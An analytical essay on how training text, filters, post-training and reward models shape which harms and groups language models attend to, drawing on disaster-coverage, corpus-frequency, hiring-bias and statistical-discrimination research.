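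The dispute matters little when a model divides money, because the split itself has consequences. It matters more for biographies, obituaries and news summaries, where the choice of what to put first can account for most of a text's effect on its subject.

Chappell and Yetter-Chappell ask instead what a failure to help reveals about a person. They begin with Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, whom a passer-by could save by ruining some expensive clothes. Walking past would be monstrous. Yet most people who could save a distant stranger by donating don't, and they aren't monsters. The usual explanations imply either that the distant stranger matters less or that nearly everyone deserves condemnation.

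Chappell and Yetter-Chappell avoid both conclusions. They argue that people's concern for others has its full effect only when something activates it, as seeing a child drown strongly does. Anyone who still walks away must have very little concern. Someone who ignores a distant famine may care a good deal more, because the famine didn't activate their concern as strongly. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a victim electric shocks. As the victim became more immediate, fewer participants obeyed the order to continue. Fewer obeyed when they had to press the victim's hand onto the shock plate than when they could only hear the victim's voice.

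This explains differences in blame, but it gives nobody a reason to help the nearer person first, since both rescues could be equally worth choosing. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell imagine an alien who finds distant suffering as gripping as nearby suffering, and conclude that it would show equal ill will by ignoring either. Failing to notice can still be a fault. In an example they borrow, a white man called Tim takes a taxi that has driven past a black woman and her daughter to reach him. It reflects badly on Tim if he doesn't notice the discrimination, and much worse if he notices and doesn't care.

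### Which of these claims need a mind

A model that leaves out B reveals a lack of benevolence only if it is the kind of thing that can care about people. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell's conclusions about blame therefore don't apply to a system judged only by its outputs, but they do apply to the official who reads the briefing. If the briefing describes A's survivors vividly and gives only a number for B, a decent official can more easily neglect B. Adding one sentence about B may not help much because, as Chappell and Yetter-Chappell point out, a charity's appeal can bring distant poverty to mind for a moment without gripping anyone.

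Watzl limits the defence of salience to conscious experience, so a developer who used it to defend a model's ordering would first have to show that the model is conscious. One of the three arguments has a counterpart that doesn't depend on consciousness, because an auditor can measure whether a system reliably puts the most urgent matter first. There is no reason to assume that a model trained on news does this. In the German newspapers that Madureira and colleagues studied, European landslides' share of coverage was more than four times their share of recorded landslides.

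Munton's account transfers more easily, since a network of probabilities involves no liking or disliking. An auditor could ask a model the same open question several hundred times and count what it mentions first. But Munton says that prejudice need not show in behaviour, and outputs are the only behaviour the auditor sees. A developer might train the model to open every briefing on B with the homeless families, but the armed group might still come up first in other tasks. Testing outputs can therefore reveal an undue ordering but can't rule one out.

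Whiteley's claims about language apply best to language models because they concern the text itself. Whiteley describes a journalist who must report one drawback and one benefit of Brexit and can choose only which to put in the headline. Readers can compare the two possible articles without knowing what the journalist was thinking, and they can do the same with two briefings from a model. A biography that opens with Korra's rape sets back her interest even if a machine wrote it. It is less clear whether a machine can disrespect her. If the biography is disrespectful, the disrespect is probably that of the people who built the system or published its text.

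A model's outputs are also easier to measure than a person's attention. According to Watzl, the ordering of a person's attention probably doesn't support statements such as "twice as much attention". We can make such statements when a model divides a relief fund, because we can compare the amounts it gives to each harm.

### What can warrant unequal attention

One flood can deserve more attention than another that is equally well documented. Four considerations can justify a difference, although people disagree about how to apply each one.

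Comparing severity is least controversial when the harms are of the same kind. If equally good evidence shows 1,000 deaths at A and 100 at B, A is the greater disaster. If B also destroyed the harvests of 10,000 families, the comparison is disputed. Some philosophers think that enough smaller losses can outweigh a death, and others deny it. Health economists often count the years of healthy life that people lose, so they give the death of a 20-year-old more weight than that of a 70-year-old. Critics call this unfair to the old. If a model combines deaths, injuries and lost harvests into a single ranking, that ranking implies answers to these questions, whether or not the model's developer intended it to.

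Need is what survivors lack and someone could still provide. A flood that kills many people may leave fewer survivors in need than a less deadly one that leaves thousands without water. Suppose the office can restore clean water to 5,000 people at A, who still have their homes, or to 3,000 at B, who have lost theirs. An office that wants to help as many people as possible will choose A, while one that gives priority to the worst off may choose B. Singer's principle is that people should prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. On this principle, distance makes no difference to need, though it can affect the cost of help.

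Responsibility can justify unequal concern for people with the same needs. If the office's own government opened the dam that flooded B, that government owes B's survivors more than a bystander does. Governments also claim special duties to their own citizens, though people disagree about how far those duties may override greater needs abroad. With a language model, people can also disagree about whose duties count. A model that B's government runs for its emergency service can reasonably put B first. A general-purpose model has no fellow citizens, and its users live in many countries. If it assumed that every user lived in a rich country, it would favour the disasters that matter most to rich countries.

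The user's task justifies much of the unequal attention in ordinary use. A student who asks about flood A should get an answer about flood A. But users' wishes can't justify all of it. In an abstract on PhilPeople, Munton asks whether search engines should also meet standards that don't depend on satisfying their users. An example from Hear This Idea shows why they might. Bing's suggestions for "why are white women so" included "beautiful", while for black women they included "angry", presumably because earlier users had searched for that. A user who asks a model for the year's worst floods is asking about severity, so listing the most written-about floods would be wrong.

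Because of these disagreements, an auditor can't call a gap unjustified without saying which grounds for unequal attention the test allows. Anyone building a benchmark that includes justified differences between groups has to choose those grounds in advance.

The amount of text written about a harm is not a reason to care more about it. Suppose a newspaper chain reprints an article about A in 50 more towns. Nobody at A has lost more, needs more or has gained a new claim on anyone as a result, so the reprints can't give a reason to care more about A.

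Heavy coverage is often a sign of a big disaster, but the Bayesian estimate already accounts for this by raising the estimated harm. Treating the volume of coverage as a further reason for concern would count the same evidence twice. Coverage may also show what readers want to know. If so, it may help a model guess what a user means by "the flood", and the user's task then justifies the extra attention. This reason doesn't apply to an aid ranking, because the user has already said what matters.

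### When a reasonable estimate comes from a faulty inquiry

A model can judge its evidence well and still know too little about B because of how someone gathered that evidence. In Multiverses, Munton illustrates the distinction with the example of a friend whose only information about vaccination comes from a person they met in a bakery. The friend's belief may fit that information perfectly, but the friend was wrong to look no further. Munton says that philosophers of knowledge have good tools for judging whether a belief fits the evidence, but few for judging what evidence a person should have looked for.

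The estimate of 360 deaths at B was reasonable because the office had only one report. Suppose local newspapers had printed 40 eyewitness accounts, but a developer had removed them from the training text because its quality filter handled the language badly. A model might still estimate B's toll sensibly from the remaining text, but the inquiry that produced the estimate would be at fault. None of these philosophers makes this argument about developers. The argument treats the developer and the model as parts of one inquiry, which seems fair because the model didn't choose its training text.

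In another of Munton's examples, two people never read Africana philosophers. One uses a library that has no such books, and the other has plenty to choose from but isn't interested, so their reading lists would look the same. Similarly, two developers could have equally little text about B's region, one because hardly any exists in digital form and the other because it decided not to pay for more. Their models could give the same estimate, and testing the estimate alone would not show which developer had neglected B.

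In a review on PhilPeople, Munton discusses the philosopher Endre Begby's related view that people can have prejudiced beliefs without any fault in their reasoning. Munton has also explored how vision could acquire a racial bias just by accurately encoding patterns in a person's surroundings. In such cases the remedy has to start with the surroundings. Training a model to weigh evidence differently would damage its sound judgment without fixing its poor data.

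No developer can collect good evidence about every flood, so not every gap in knowledge is a failure. Munton (2026) calls the difficulty of separating acceptable from criticisable ignorance the permissibility problem, and argues in an abstract on PhilPeople that the standard theories of knowledge are poorly suited to solving it. A gap is more open to criticism if the developer knew about it, could have filled it at a modest cost, and sells the model for decisions that depend on it. A developer would meet all three conditions if it found that its model covered B's region poorly, could have improved the coverage at a modest cost, and instead marketed the model to aid agencies without a warning. The maker of a recipe assistant with the same gap would not meet the third condition, because its product isn't sold for decisions about floods.

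Poor training data are a weaker excuse when a model can search the web. Suppose it runs ten searches about A and one about B, then summarises the results faithfully. Its estimates fit the pages it found, but the model itself searched unequally. Before the office divides any money, it can check the search log and have the model run nine more searches about B.

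## How training text and feedback shift attention without adding evidence

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. US television news covered the shooting extensively but did not cover the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. Two days later the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, so its victims received US government relief, while the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

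Training a language model on that coverage would give it more information about the less deadly storm than about the deadlier one. Editors choose what to cover long before a developer collects any text. The developer then decides which pages to keep and which answers to reward. At each step, a harm can gain or lose attention even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

### Which disasters make the news

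*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) opens with these two storms, then studies about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Eisensee and Strömberg took the disasters from EM-DAT and searched summaries of the evening news on the main US networks for each country and type of disaster. The networks covered about 10% of the disasters.

Large disasters attract both reporters and aid, so coverage and relief would rise together even if officials never watched the news. To get around this, the researchers looked at what else was in the news when disasters struck. The Olympic Games, for example, take up a lot of airtime but don't affect how badly a storm hurts people in India. US officials were less likely to declare a disaster during the Games, and at other times when big stories filled the broadcasts, even after the researchers accounted for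 the numbers killed and affected. The researchers conclude that other stories push disasters out of the news and that victims lose relief as a result.

The resulting gaps in a news archive are unrelated to how much people suffered. A model can't easily correct for them, because the remaining text doesn't show where stories are missing.

Location also affected coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster in Africa has to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe to get the same expected coverage, and that a drought has to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) gives a ratio of 45 for Africa compared with Europe.

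These ratios compare deaths, not airtime. According to Our World in Data, the networks covered more than 15% of disasters in Europe and less than 5% of those in Africa, roughly a threefold difference before any adjustment for size or type. The ratio in deaths can be much larger because the chance of coverage rises slowly with the death toll, so it takes many more deaths to make up for a modest disadvantage in coverage. A 40-fold ratio in deaths therefore doesn't mean that a news archive contains 40 times as much text about Eastern European disasters.

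The pattern in more recent news is somewhat different. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searched 42 million online articles in English, Spanish and French for coverage of 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. The researchers selected articles by keyword and date, then used a language model to check whether the opening sentences discussed a recent event of that kind in that country. The remaining 27,441 articles were spread very unevenly across the events. The median event had 13 articles in English, and the most heavily covered had 2,405.

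The number of deaths explains only part of the difference in coverage. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person and got 2,617 articles across the three languages, while Cyclone Amphan killed 26 people in Bangladesh and got 1,437.

The researchers then used regressions to see which features of a country predict how much coverage its disasters and attacks receive, on average. For US media, the data covered 128 countries. More deaths predicted more coverage of both disasters and attacks, as did higher GDP. Being in Africa or Europe made no significant difference once the model included GDP. A disaster in Nigeria still needed 10 times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same attention, and a terrorist attack needed 21 times as many.

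Cai and colleagues suggest that GDP, not geography, explains why African disasters get less coverage. That is plausible, but most African countries have a low GDP, so the regression has few rich African countries to help separate the two explanations. They also call trade with the United States the best predictor of US coverage of attacks, although its estimated effect on that coverage is not statistically significant. In their regressions across several reporting countries, trade is a significant predictor for attacks in all three languages.

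Their work also raises a doubt about the older study. When they tried its keyword method on their own articles, only about a fifth of the matches for one event were correct. The original search may have been more accurate, because it used summaries of television news rather than online articles. Still, the ratio of 40 is best treated as a rough figure for US television in a mostly Cold War period, when Eastern Europe especially interested American viewers.

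A country's wealth is no reason to care more about its dead. But wealth may bring more reporters and better records, in which case some of the extra articles about those deaths contain extra evidence. Others will be copies, like those Cage and colleagues traced in French news, and counting articles doesn't separate the copies from the articles with new evidence.

### How researchers count names in a training corpus

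The simplest way to count how often two terms appear together in training text is to search the stored documents, but this can include pairs that the model never processes together. Developers cut documents into sequences of fixed length before training, so a town and its death toll can be in the same article but never in the same sequence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, wrote a tool that counts within the training sequences. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took 900 processors roughly a day. The pair counts from whole documents were slightly higher but agreed closely with those from the sequences.

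The researchers used the counts to study how models store facts, such as which city is the capital of which country. For some kinds of fact, one simple calculation turns the model's internal state for any first name, such as a country, into its state for the matching second name, such as the capital. How well the calculation worked had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two names appeared together, compared with 0.66 for how often the first name appeared at all and 0.59 for the second. In one of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, the calculation worked consistently once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average.

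If disasters work in the same way, a thousand articles about the football club in flood B's district would add little to the model's information about the flood. Text would have to mention the district and the flood together to add much. An audit that counts only mentions of the district's name could therefore greatly overstate how much the training text contained about the flood.

Names also have variants. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* combines the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." This is manageable for countries, but a displaced community may have several names, some of which also refer to other things.

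In the training text of OLMo-2, a later version of the same open model, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. A few of the 215 countries and territories in the study account for a large share of all mentions. Those with more land tend to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between mentions and land area on logarithmic scales.

So a model that hasn't learned two countries' areas can guess that the one that appears more often in its training text is larger. If mentions and areas both followed a normal curve on those scales, this guess would be right for about 71% of pairs. It fails for France and Brazil, because France has about three times as many mentions but Brazil is about 15 times as large.

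### What happens when the counts change

To find out whether models use this shortcut, the researchers trained small models from scratch and tracked their answers. Models of this size didn't learn the task from ordinary text alone, so the researchers added artificial sentences that each gave the correct answer to a comparison. Early in training, the models mostly chose the country they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose the country named first, or the one named last, in the question. They learned to choose the larger country only if the artificial sentences made up enough of the text; otherwise they kept choosing by position.

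Adding more of these correct answers did not change the early preference for frequent names. The preference became much weaker when the researchers selected ordinary text in which the countries appeared about equally often. It nearly disappeared when they evened out the artificial sentences as well, and the models then learned the correct method soonest. This is good evidence that uneven counts cause the shortcut, at least in small models.

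The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the experiment. To even out the counts, they had to replace some of the text, which could mean less text about US politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar. The models' training text therefore differed in subject as well as in country.

Large models show a similar pattern, though nobody changed the counts in their training text. The researchers tested the largest OLMo-2 model on 18 tasks, which included comparing universities by size and people by year of birth. At the earliest available point in training, the best predictor of its answers on 15 of the tasks was how often each name had appeared in its training text by then. Those 15 include eight of the nine tasks in which the model had to pick the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Of the four models, only the two larger ones eventually learned to compare countries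 by area.

Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequent one. Part of this difference could come from the difficulty of the pairs rather than from the frequency shortcut. Frequent countries tend to be larger, so when the rarer country is the larger of the two, their areas will often be close, which makes the comparison harder for anyone.

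None of these tasks involved harm, but a model with no reliable death toll for either flood would be in a similar position and might guess that the more familiar flood was deadlier. Without other evidence, that isn't a bad guess. If the user supplies both tolls and the model still relies on familiarity, this is an evidence-use failure, meaning that the model has relevant evidence but doesn't use it correctly.

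Bigger models may not fix the problem evenly. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's answers to opinion surveys. Predictions generally improved with scale, but more slowly for populations poorly represented in English web text.

### What filters remove

Besides the quality filters, developers use filters that remove abusive or pornographic text, and these can affect some groups more than others.

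Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin. Two are word lists and two are classifiers trained to recognise abusive text. One list, of sexual vocabulary, flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender. It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The other list, of slurs, flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often.

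These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the filters flagged, so they don't measure the share of all text about transgender people or women that a developer would lose. They vary greatly with the choice of filter. For sentences about Central Americans, the sexual word list flagged 99.3%, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%.

Some of that text may be worth removing. If the web contains a lot of pornographic advertising that names Central American nationalities, a model loses nothing of value when a developer deletes it. But a word list ignores context, so it also deletes reports on sexual violence that contain the same words, which removes evidence about a harm along with the mention.

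Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure for flagged text in general could be quite different. Two readers are also too few to settle what counts as harmful. But even if the true share is much lower, the filters are probably deleting a lot of text that a person would keep.

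The study also tested three guardrails, programs that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs. All three flagged sentences about women and transgender people more often than comparison sentences. Mentions of a group can therefore be removed before training, and guardrails can block some of the remaining ones when a user asks about the group.

### What a model writes when it has seen little

We can know that a corpus is uneven without knowing how that affects the model's output. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried to trace outputs back to the training text. They asked OLMo-7B to complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably likes to eat or is wearing. They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures, then looked up the foods and garments in the model's training text.

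The tracing compares cultures. For example, the researchers found the documents that mention kimonos close to a culture's name, and kept those in which that culture is prominent compared with all the others. They then calculated what share of all documents about kimonos they had kept for each culture. If the share for Japan was far higher than the shares for other cultures, they counted the link between kimonos and Japan as memorised.

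Cultures that appear in more documents tended to have more memorised foods (rank correlation 0.67) and more memorised clothes (0.54). All but 13 cultures had at least one memorised food, but only 45 had any memorised garment. The number of documents still leaves much unexplained. The five cultures with the most memorised foods were Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria, and the United States was not among them.

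Most completions weren't specific to any culture. Foods that the model produced for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken and rice, made up only 4% of the different foods it mentioned but 79% of its food answers. Garments such as jeans and shirts made up 91% of its clothing answers. The model also attributed items from one culture to another, for example by describing Koreans as wearing kimonos. It more often took these items from cultures with many training documents, and for food, it more often attributed them to cultures with few.

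A relief briefing could go wrong in the same way. If there is little text about B's district, a model might refer vaguely to "homes" and "families" there while naming the streets and schools at A, or it might falsely attribute details from a better-known flood to B. Neither error would mean that the model gives less weight to a death at B.

### What post-training changes

The causes discussed so far lie in pretraining text, but the example answers and feedback used in post-training can also shift a model's attention. When a judge prefers one answer about a flood to another, that preference adds no new information about the flood. The best measurement of how post-training changes a model's treatment of groups concerns hiring rather than harm.

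In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between job candidates in 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour data and made eight versions of each résumé, each stating a different combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each model made 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates who differed in qualifications as well as in these labels. They used a regression to estimate how much each label and qualification affected the choices.

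Nine of the models were base models, which have only been pretrained. The other 20 were instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to act as assistants. The base models showed small effects for all three groups. Among equally qualified candidates, the instruction-tuned models chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often. The advantage for women was equivalent to about one extra year of education, and the advantage for Black candidates to about eight extra months.

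To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared each of ten base models with an instruction-tuned model of the same architecture. They compared their results with a review of 169 field experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to human employers.

| Candidates | Human employers | Instruction-tuned models | Growth of the models' effect in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
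| Women | 4% more positive responses | Chosen 13% more often | 396% |
| Black candidates | 32% fewer | Chosen 8% more often | 413% |
| Disabled candidates | 41% fewer | Chosen 6% less often | 152% |

The comparison with employers is loose because an employer can respond to both applicants or to neither, while the models had to pick one of two and were given each candidate's group explicitly. The comparison between the two models in each pair is much stronger because they differ mostly in post-training.

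The growth figures need care, however, because the base models barely responded to anything. Post-training also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The effects for women and Black candidates grew somewhat more than these weights, so the labels came to matter more compared with qualifications. The disability penalty grew less, so it shrank by at least a quarter when measured in years of education or any other qualification, even though disabled candidates lost more jobs because of it after post-training.

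Part of the pattern looks like a difference in beliefs. The instruction-tuned models gave candidates from all three groups more credit for the same general skills, as an employer might if they thought these candidates had more to overcome. When a résumé listed no work experience, the models marked down all three groups further, which would fit lower expectations of these candidates when there is less information about them. Disabled candidates gained the least from the extra credit for skills and lost slightly more when work experience was missing. Wang and colleagues leave open whether any of this is reasonable inference or harmful bias.

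### Does the training data explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. They had language models classify 110,295 example conversations about safety by whether each mentions gender, race or disability. The shares were close, with 5.8% mentioning gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gaps were wider for conversations about how people in the group are or should be treated, where disability had 22% fewer than gender and 33% fewer than race. For conversations that advocate equal standing for the group, disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

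The group with the least supportive text also fared worst. The researchers found a similar order inside the largest Olmo-3 model, where post-training shifted the internal effect of the disability label less favourably than the effects of the other two labels.

This link is only a correlation. Nobody retrained a model with more text about disability to see whether the penalty fell. The safety conversations are only about 5% of the examples in that dataset, and the rest went unclassified. With only three groups, the one with the least text would also fare worst a third of the time by chance. The order of the other two groups doesn't fit well, because race had more text about treatment and equality than gender, yet post-training helped women more than Black candidates across the ten pairs.

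Even a firm result would apply only to hiring. The study offers no data on whether a model that favours Black job applicants also gives more attention to disasters in mostly Black countries. It does show that post-training can change how a model treats groups without giving it any new facts about the people it compares.

### Favour can reverse

If a model's treatment of a group depended only on the amount of text about that group, similar corpora should produce similar preferences. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The models saw each application separately and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

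GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, produced a yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with Fortune 500 companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two more also favoured Black names, but their results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant difference. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and then to almost nothing in 2026.

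The balance of text about Black and White Americans is unlikely to have reversed in so short a time. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the shift, which fits the matched pairs in the previous study. But they didn't test this, and the newer models also have different pretraining text, filters and sizes. Their panel has only one model from 2023, so it can't show what was typical that year. Size or training details clearly matter within a generation, since Meta's smaller Llama model from 2024 had the largest gap in favour of Black names and its larger one had almost no gap.

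Post-training can also disadvantage a group because of how its members write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers in place of the judges during training. They used software to rewrite 1,843 sets of prompts and answers in African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the rewrite, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the rewritten version it scored an answer that gave out a number higher than the refusal.

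All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions than to the rewritten ones. That result may reflect the rewriting as much as the dialect, because speakers had rated such rewritten text as only moderately natural. The researchers therefore repeated this test with 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts, which reward models normally need, so this test isn't conclusive either. Mire and colleagues have good evidence that reward models score answers in the dialect less accurately, but mixed evidence that they give the dialect lower scores.

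The accuracy problem could matter for reports of harm. If survivors of flood B describe it in a dialect that the reward model handles badly, training might teach the language model to leave out their words or to misjudge which account is more useful, no matter how much testimony the corpus contains.

### What a link with mention counts can show

More text about a group doesn't necessarily make a model favour it, because the effect depends on what the text contains. In the earlier example with two briefings, a hundred more articles about the armed group in B's district would raise the district's mention count but might push the homeless families further down the page. Post-training can then strengthen or reverse what the model learned from the text. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model treats a group well just because the group appears often in the training text.

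It is just as risky to argue in the other direction, that a model misuses mention counts because its answers correlate with them. A model that knew the exact area of every country and never used a shortcut would still give answers that correlate with mention counts at 0.62 on logarithmic scales, because the true areas do. Deadly disasters also get more coverage, so a model that rated disasters perfectly by death toll would tend to give higher ratings to those with more articles.

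Only cases where the counts and the facts disagree, such as France and Brazil, can separate the two explanations. For harms, an auditor needs a heavily covered disaster that killed few people and a little-covered one that killed many. The auditor also has to know that the model had good evidence about both. Otherwise, favouring the famous disaster could be a sensible guess by a model that had no data on the other death toll.

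## Why unequal outputs do not reveal their cause

When a model favours a heavily covered disaster, an auditor can measure how much attention each harm received. The auditor can't see the model's estimate of each harm or the moral weight its output gives each group. If the model shares out money in proportion to both, then:

attention = moral weight × estimated harm

Dividing the equation for flood A by the one for flood B gives:

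attention to A / attention to B = (moral weight of A / moral weight of B) × (estimated harm at A / estimated harm at B)

The relief office sees only the left side of the equation. If A gets 68% of the fund and B gets 32%, the left side is about 2.1, and the right side could be any two ratios that multiply to that number.

### One ratio, many explanations

Three quite different models would produce this split. The Bayesian formula gave the estimates of 771 for ten independent reports and 360 for one.

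| What the model does | Estimated deaths at A | Estimated deaths at B | Weight of a death at A relative to one at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ten independent reports on A and one on B | 771 | 360 | 1 |
| Judges the floods equal but favours A's people | 360 | 360 | 2.14 |
| Counts ten copies of one report on A as ten reports | 771 | 360 | 1 |

The model with ten real reports and the model with ten copies have the same numbers in every column. Only their evidence differs, and the model with the copies should have estimated 360 for A. Even an auditor who could read both models' estimates perfectly would have to trace the reports to tell the two models apart.

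A combination of unequal estimates and unequal weights could also produce the same split. A model might estimate 540 deaths at A and 360 at B, and count a death at A as 1.43 deaths at B. Or it might overestimate A's toll at 1,080, keep B's at 360, and count a death at B as 1.4 deaths at A. The second model gives more weight to each death at B, yet it still gives A more than twice as much money. An even split doesn't prove neutrality either, since a model could estimate twice as many deaths at A and give each of them half the weight.

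The formula is also a simplification. If a model's spending rose with the square of the estimated toll, estimates of 527 and 360 would produce the ratio of 2.14 even with equal weights. Asking the model a thousand times would measure the ratio more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

### Three types of discrimination

Economists have studied the same problem in hiring, lending and policing for decades. They define discrimination as treating otherwise identical people differently because of their group, and they traditionally recognise two sources. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, an employer dislikes dealing with a group and so hires fewer of its members. In statistical discrimination, the employer can't observe how productive an applicant is and relies on the group's average instead.

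Economists usually assume that an employer's beliefs about a group are accurate. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption and distinguish accurate from inaccurate statistical discrimination. An employer can be wrong because of a stereotype or because of missing information, such as not knowing that only the strongest members of one group apply.

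In the table, the model that favours A's people resembles a taste-based discriminator. The model with ten real reports resembles an accurate statistical discriminator, and the model with ten copies resembles an inaccurate one. Accurate statistical discrimination can still be unacceptable. US police officers, for example, generally may not use a driver's race to decide whether to search, even if it would improve their guesses.

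Bohren and colleagues use a simple hiring model to show how different employers can behave identically. Each applicant takes a test, and the employer estimates the applicant's productivity by averaging the test score, with a weight of 0.8, and the mean for the applicant's group, with a weight of 0.2. This is the same calculation as for the floods, with k at 0.8. The employer hires anyone whose estimated productivity reaches a set threshold.

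Suppose the employer believes that group M has a mean of 5 and sets the bar at 6. An applicant from M then needs a score of 6.25, because 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. The employer demands 6.75 from applicants in group F. Any of these employers would do so:

| Employer | Believed mean of group F | Weight on the test score for F | Bar for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is prejudiced against F | 5 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
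| Is mildly prejudiced and thinks F somewhat weaker | 4.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Thinks F much weaker | 3 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Thinks the test less reliable for F | 5 | 0.57 | 6 |

The three rows with a weight of 0.8 use the paper's numbers, and the other row follows from its formula. Bohren and colleagues call the set of all combinations of beliefs and preferences that lead to the same decisions an isodiscrimination curve, by analogy with the indifference curves of consumer theory. They prove that each curve with discrimination against F contains an employer without prejudice and an employer who holds the same beliefs about both groups. A researcher who sends out matched applications can therefore find the employer's curve, but not the employer's position on it. For the two floods, the curve consists of all pairs of ratios that multiply to 2.14.

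The employer who distrusts the test is the closest parallel to unequal documentation. This employer has nothing against group F and doesn't think its members less able, but gives their test scores less weight.

If the true mean of group F is 4.5, a researcher who assumes that all employers know this will conclude that each has a bar of 6.3 for group F. The researcher will be right about the mildly prejudiced employer, but will underestimate the strongly prejudiced employer's bias and attribute prejudice to the two employers who have none.

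### A preference that was mostly a mistake

This assumption is very common in economics. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. Almost all found discrimination, and 49 tried to separate tastes from statistical reasoning. Only seven tested whether the beliefs behind that reasoning might be wrong. In the published version, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) give the share as fewer than 7%.

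To show how much the assumption can matter, they ran an online hiring experiment. First, 589 people in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Then 577 others acted as employers. Each saw 20 profiles that listed nationality, gender and age among details such as a favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. Employers earned one cent for every correct answer by a worker they hired, so an employer who cared only about money should have offered about one cent more for each extra correct answer they expected.

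| Average difference | Indian minus American workers | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offer, in cents | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Correct answers | −0.7 | +3.3 |
| Correct answers that employers expected | +2.7 | +1.9 |

Employers offered Indian workers more, although Americans did slightly better on the test. When the researchers asked the employers to guess each group's average score, the employers guessed that Indians would do considerably better. That mistake is large enough to explain the whole wage gap, and the 0.6 cents left over suggest a slight bias against Indian workers. A researcher who compared only wages and performance would instead conclude that employers simply preferred Indian workers.

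People may invent beliefs to justify their choices, so the researchers offered half of the employers a large reward for accurate guesses. The guesses hardly changed. But an individual employer's beliefs correlated only weakly with that employer's wages (0.10 to 0.15).

The researchers then told the employers how each group had actually scored and asked for ten more offers. The advantage for Indian workers fell from 2.1 cents to 1.1. When the analysis compared offers by the same employer and controlled for the other characteristics, the advantage fell from 2.0 cents to 0.4. But the gap between men and women widened from 1.1 cents to 1.7, because employers had underestimated how much better the men in this group did.

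The two methods lead to different conclusions about the remaining gap. An employer who believed the new figures and cared only about money would have offered Americans slightly more. The employers still offered Indians more, so either they only partly believed the figures or they had some preference for Indian workers, which is the opposite of what the stated beliefs suggest. The researchers didn't ask for beliefs a second time, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Mistaken beliefs still seem to explain most of the original gap, since both methods support that conclusion.

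### What more data can settle

Bohren and colleagues consider several kinds of data that could narrow down the source of a gap.

| Extra data | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes for each group | Accurate beliefs alone can't explain the gap, if the outcomes don't fit it | Whether the source is a mistake, a preference or both |
| The evaluator's stated beliefs | How large the preference is, once beliefs are accounted for | Whether the beliefs are accurate, and whether they are sincere |
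| More signals of the same kind | How large the preference is | Which belief about the group differs |
| Credible information about the groups | Whether correcting a mistake changes the behaviour | Whether someone who doesn't change is prejudiced or just unconvinced |

An auditor needs both stated beliefs and true outcomes to separate all three types of discrimination. For wars and disasters, the true outcomes are often harder to get.

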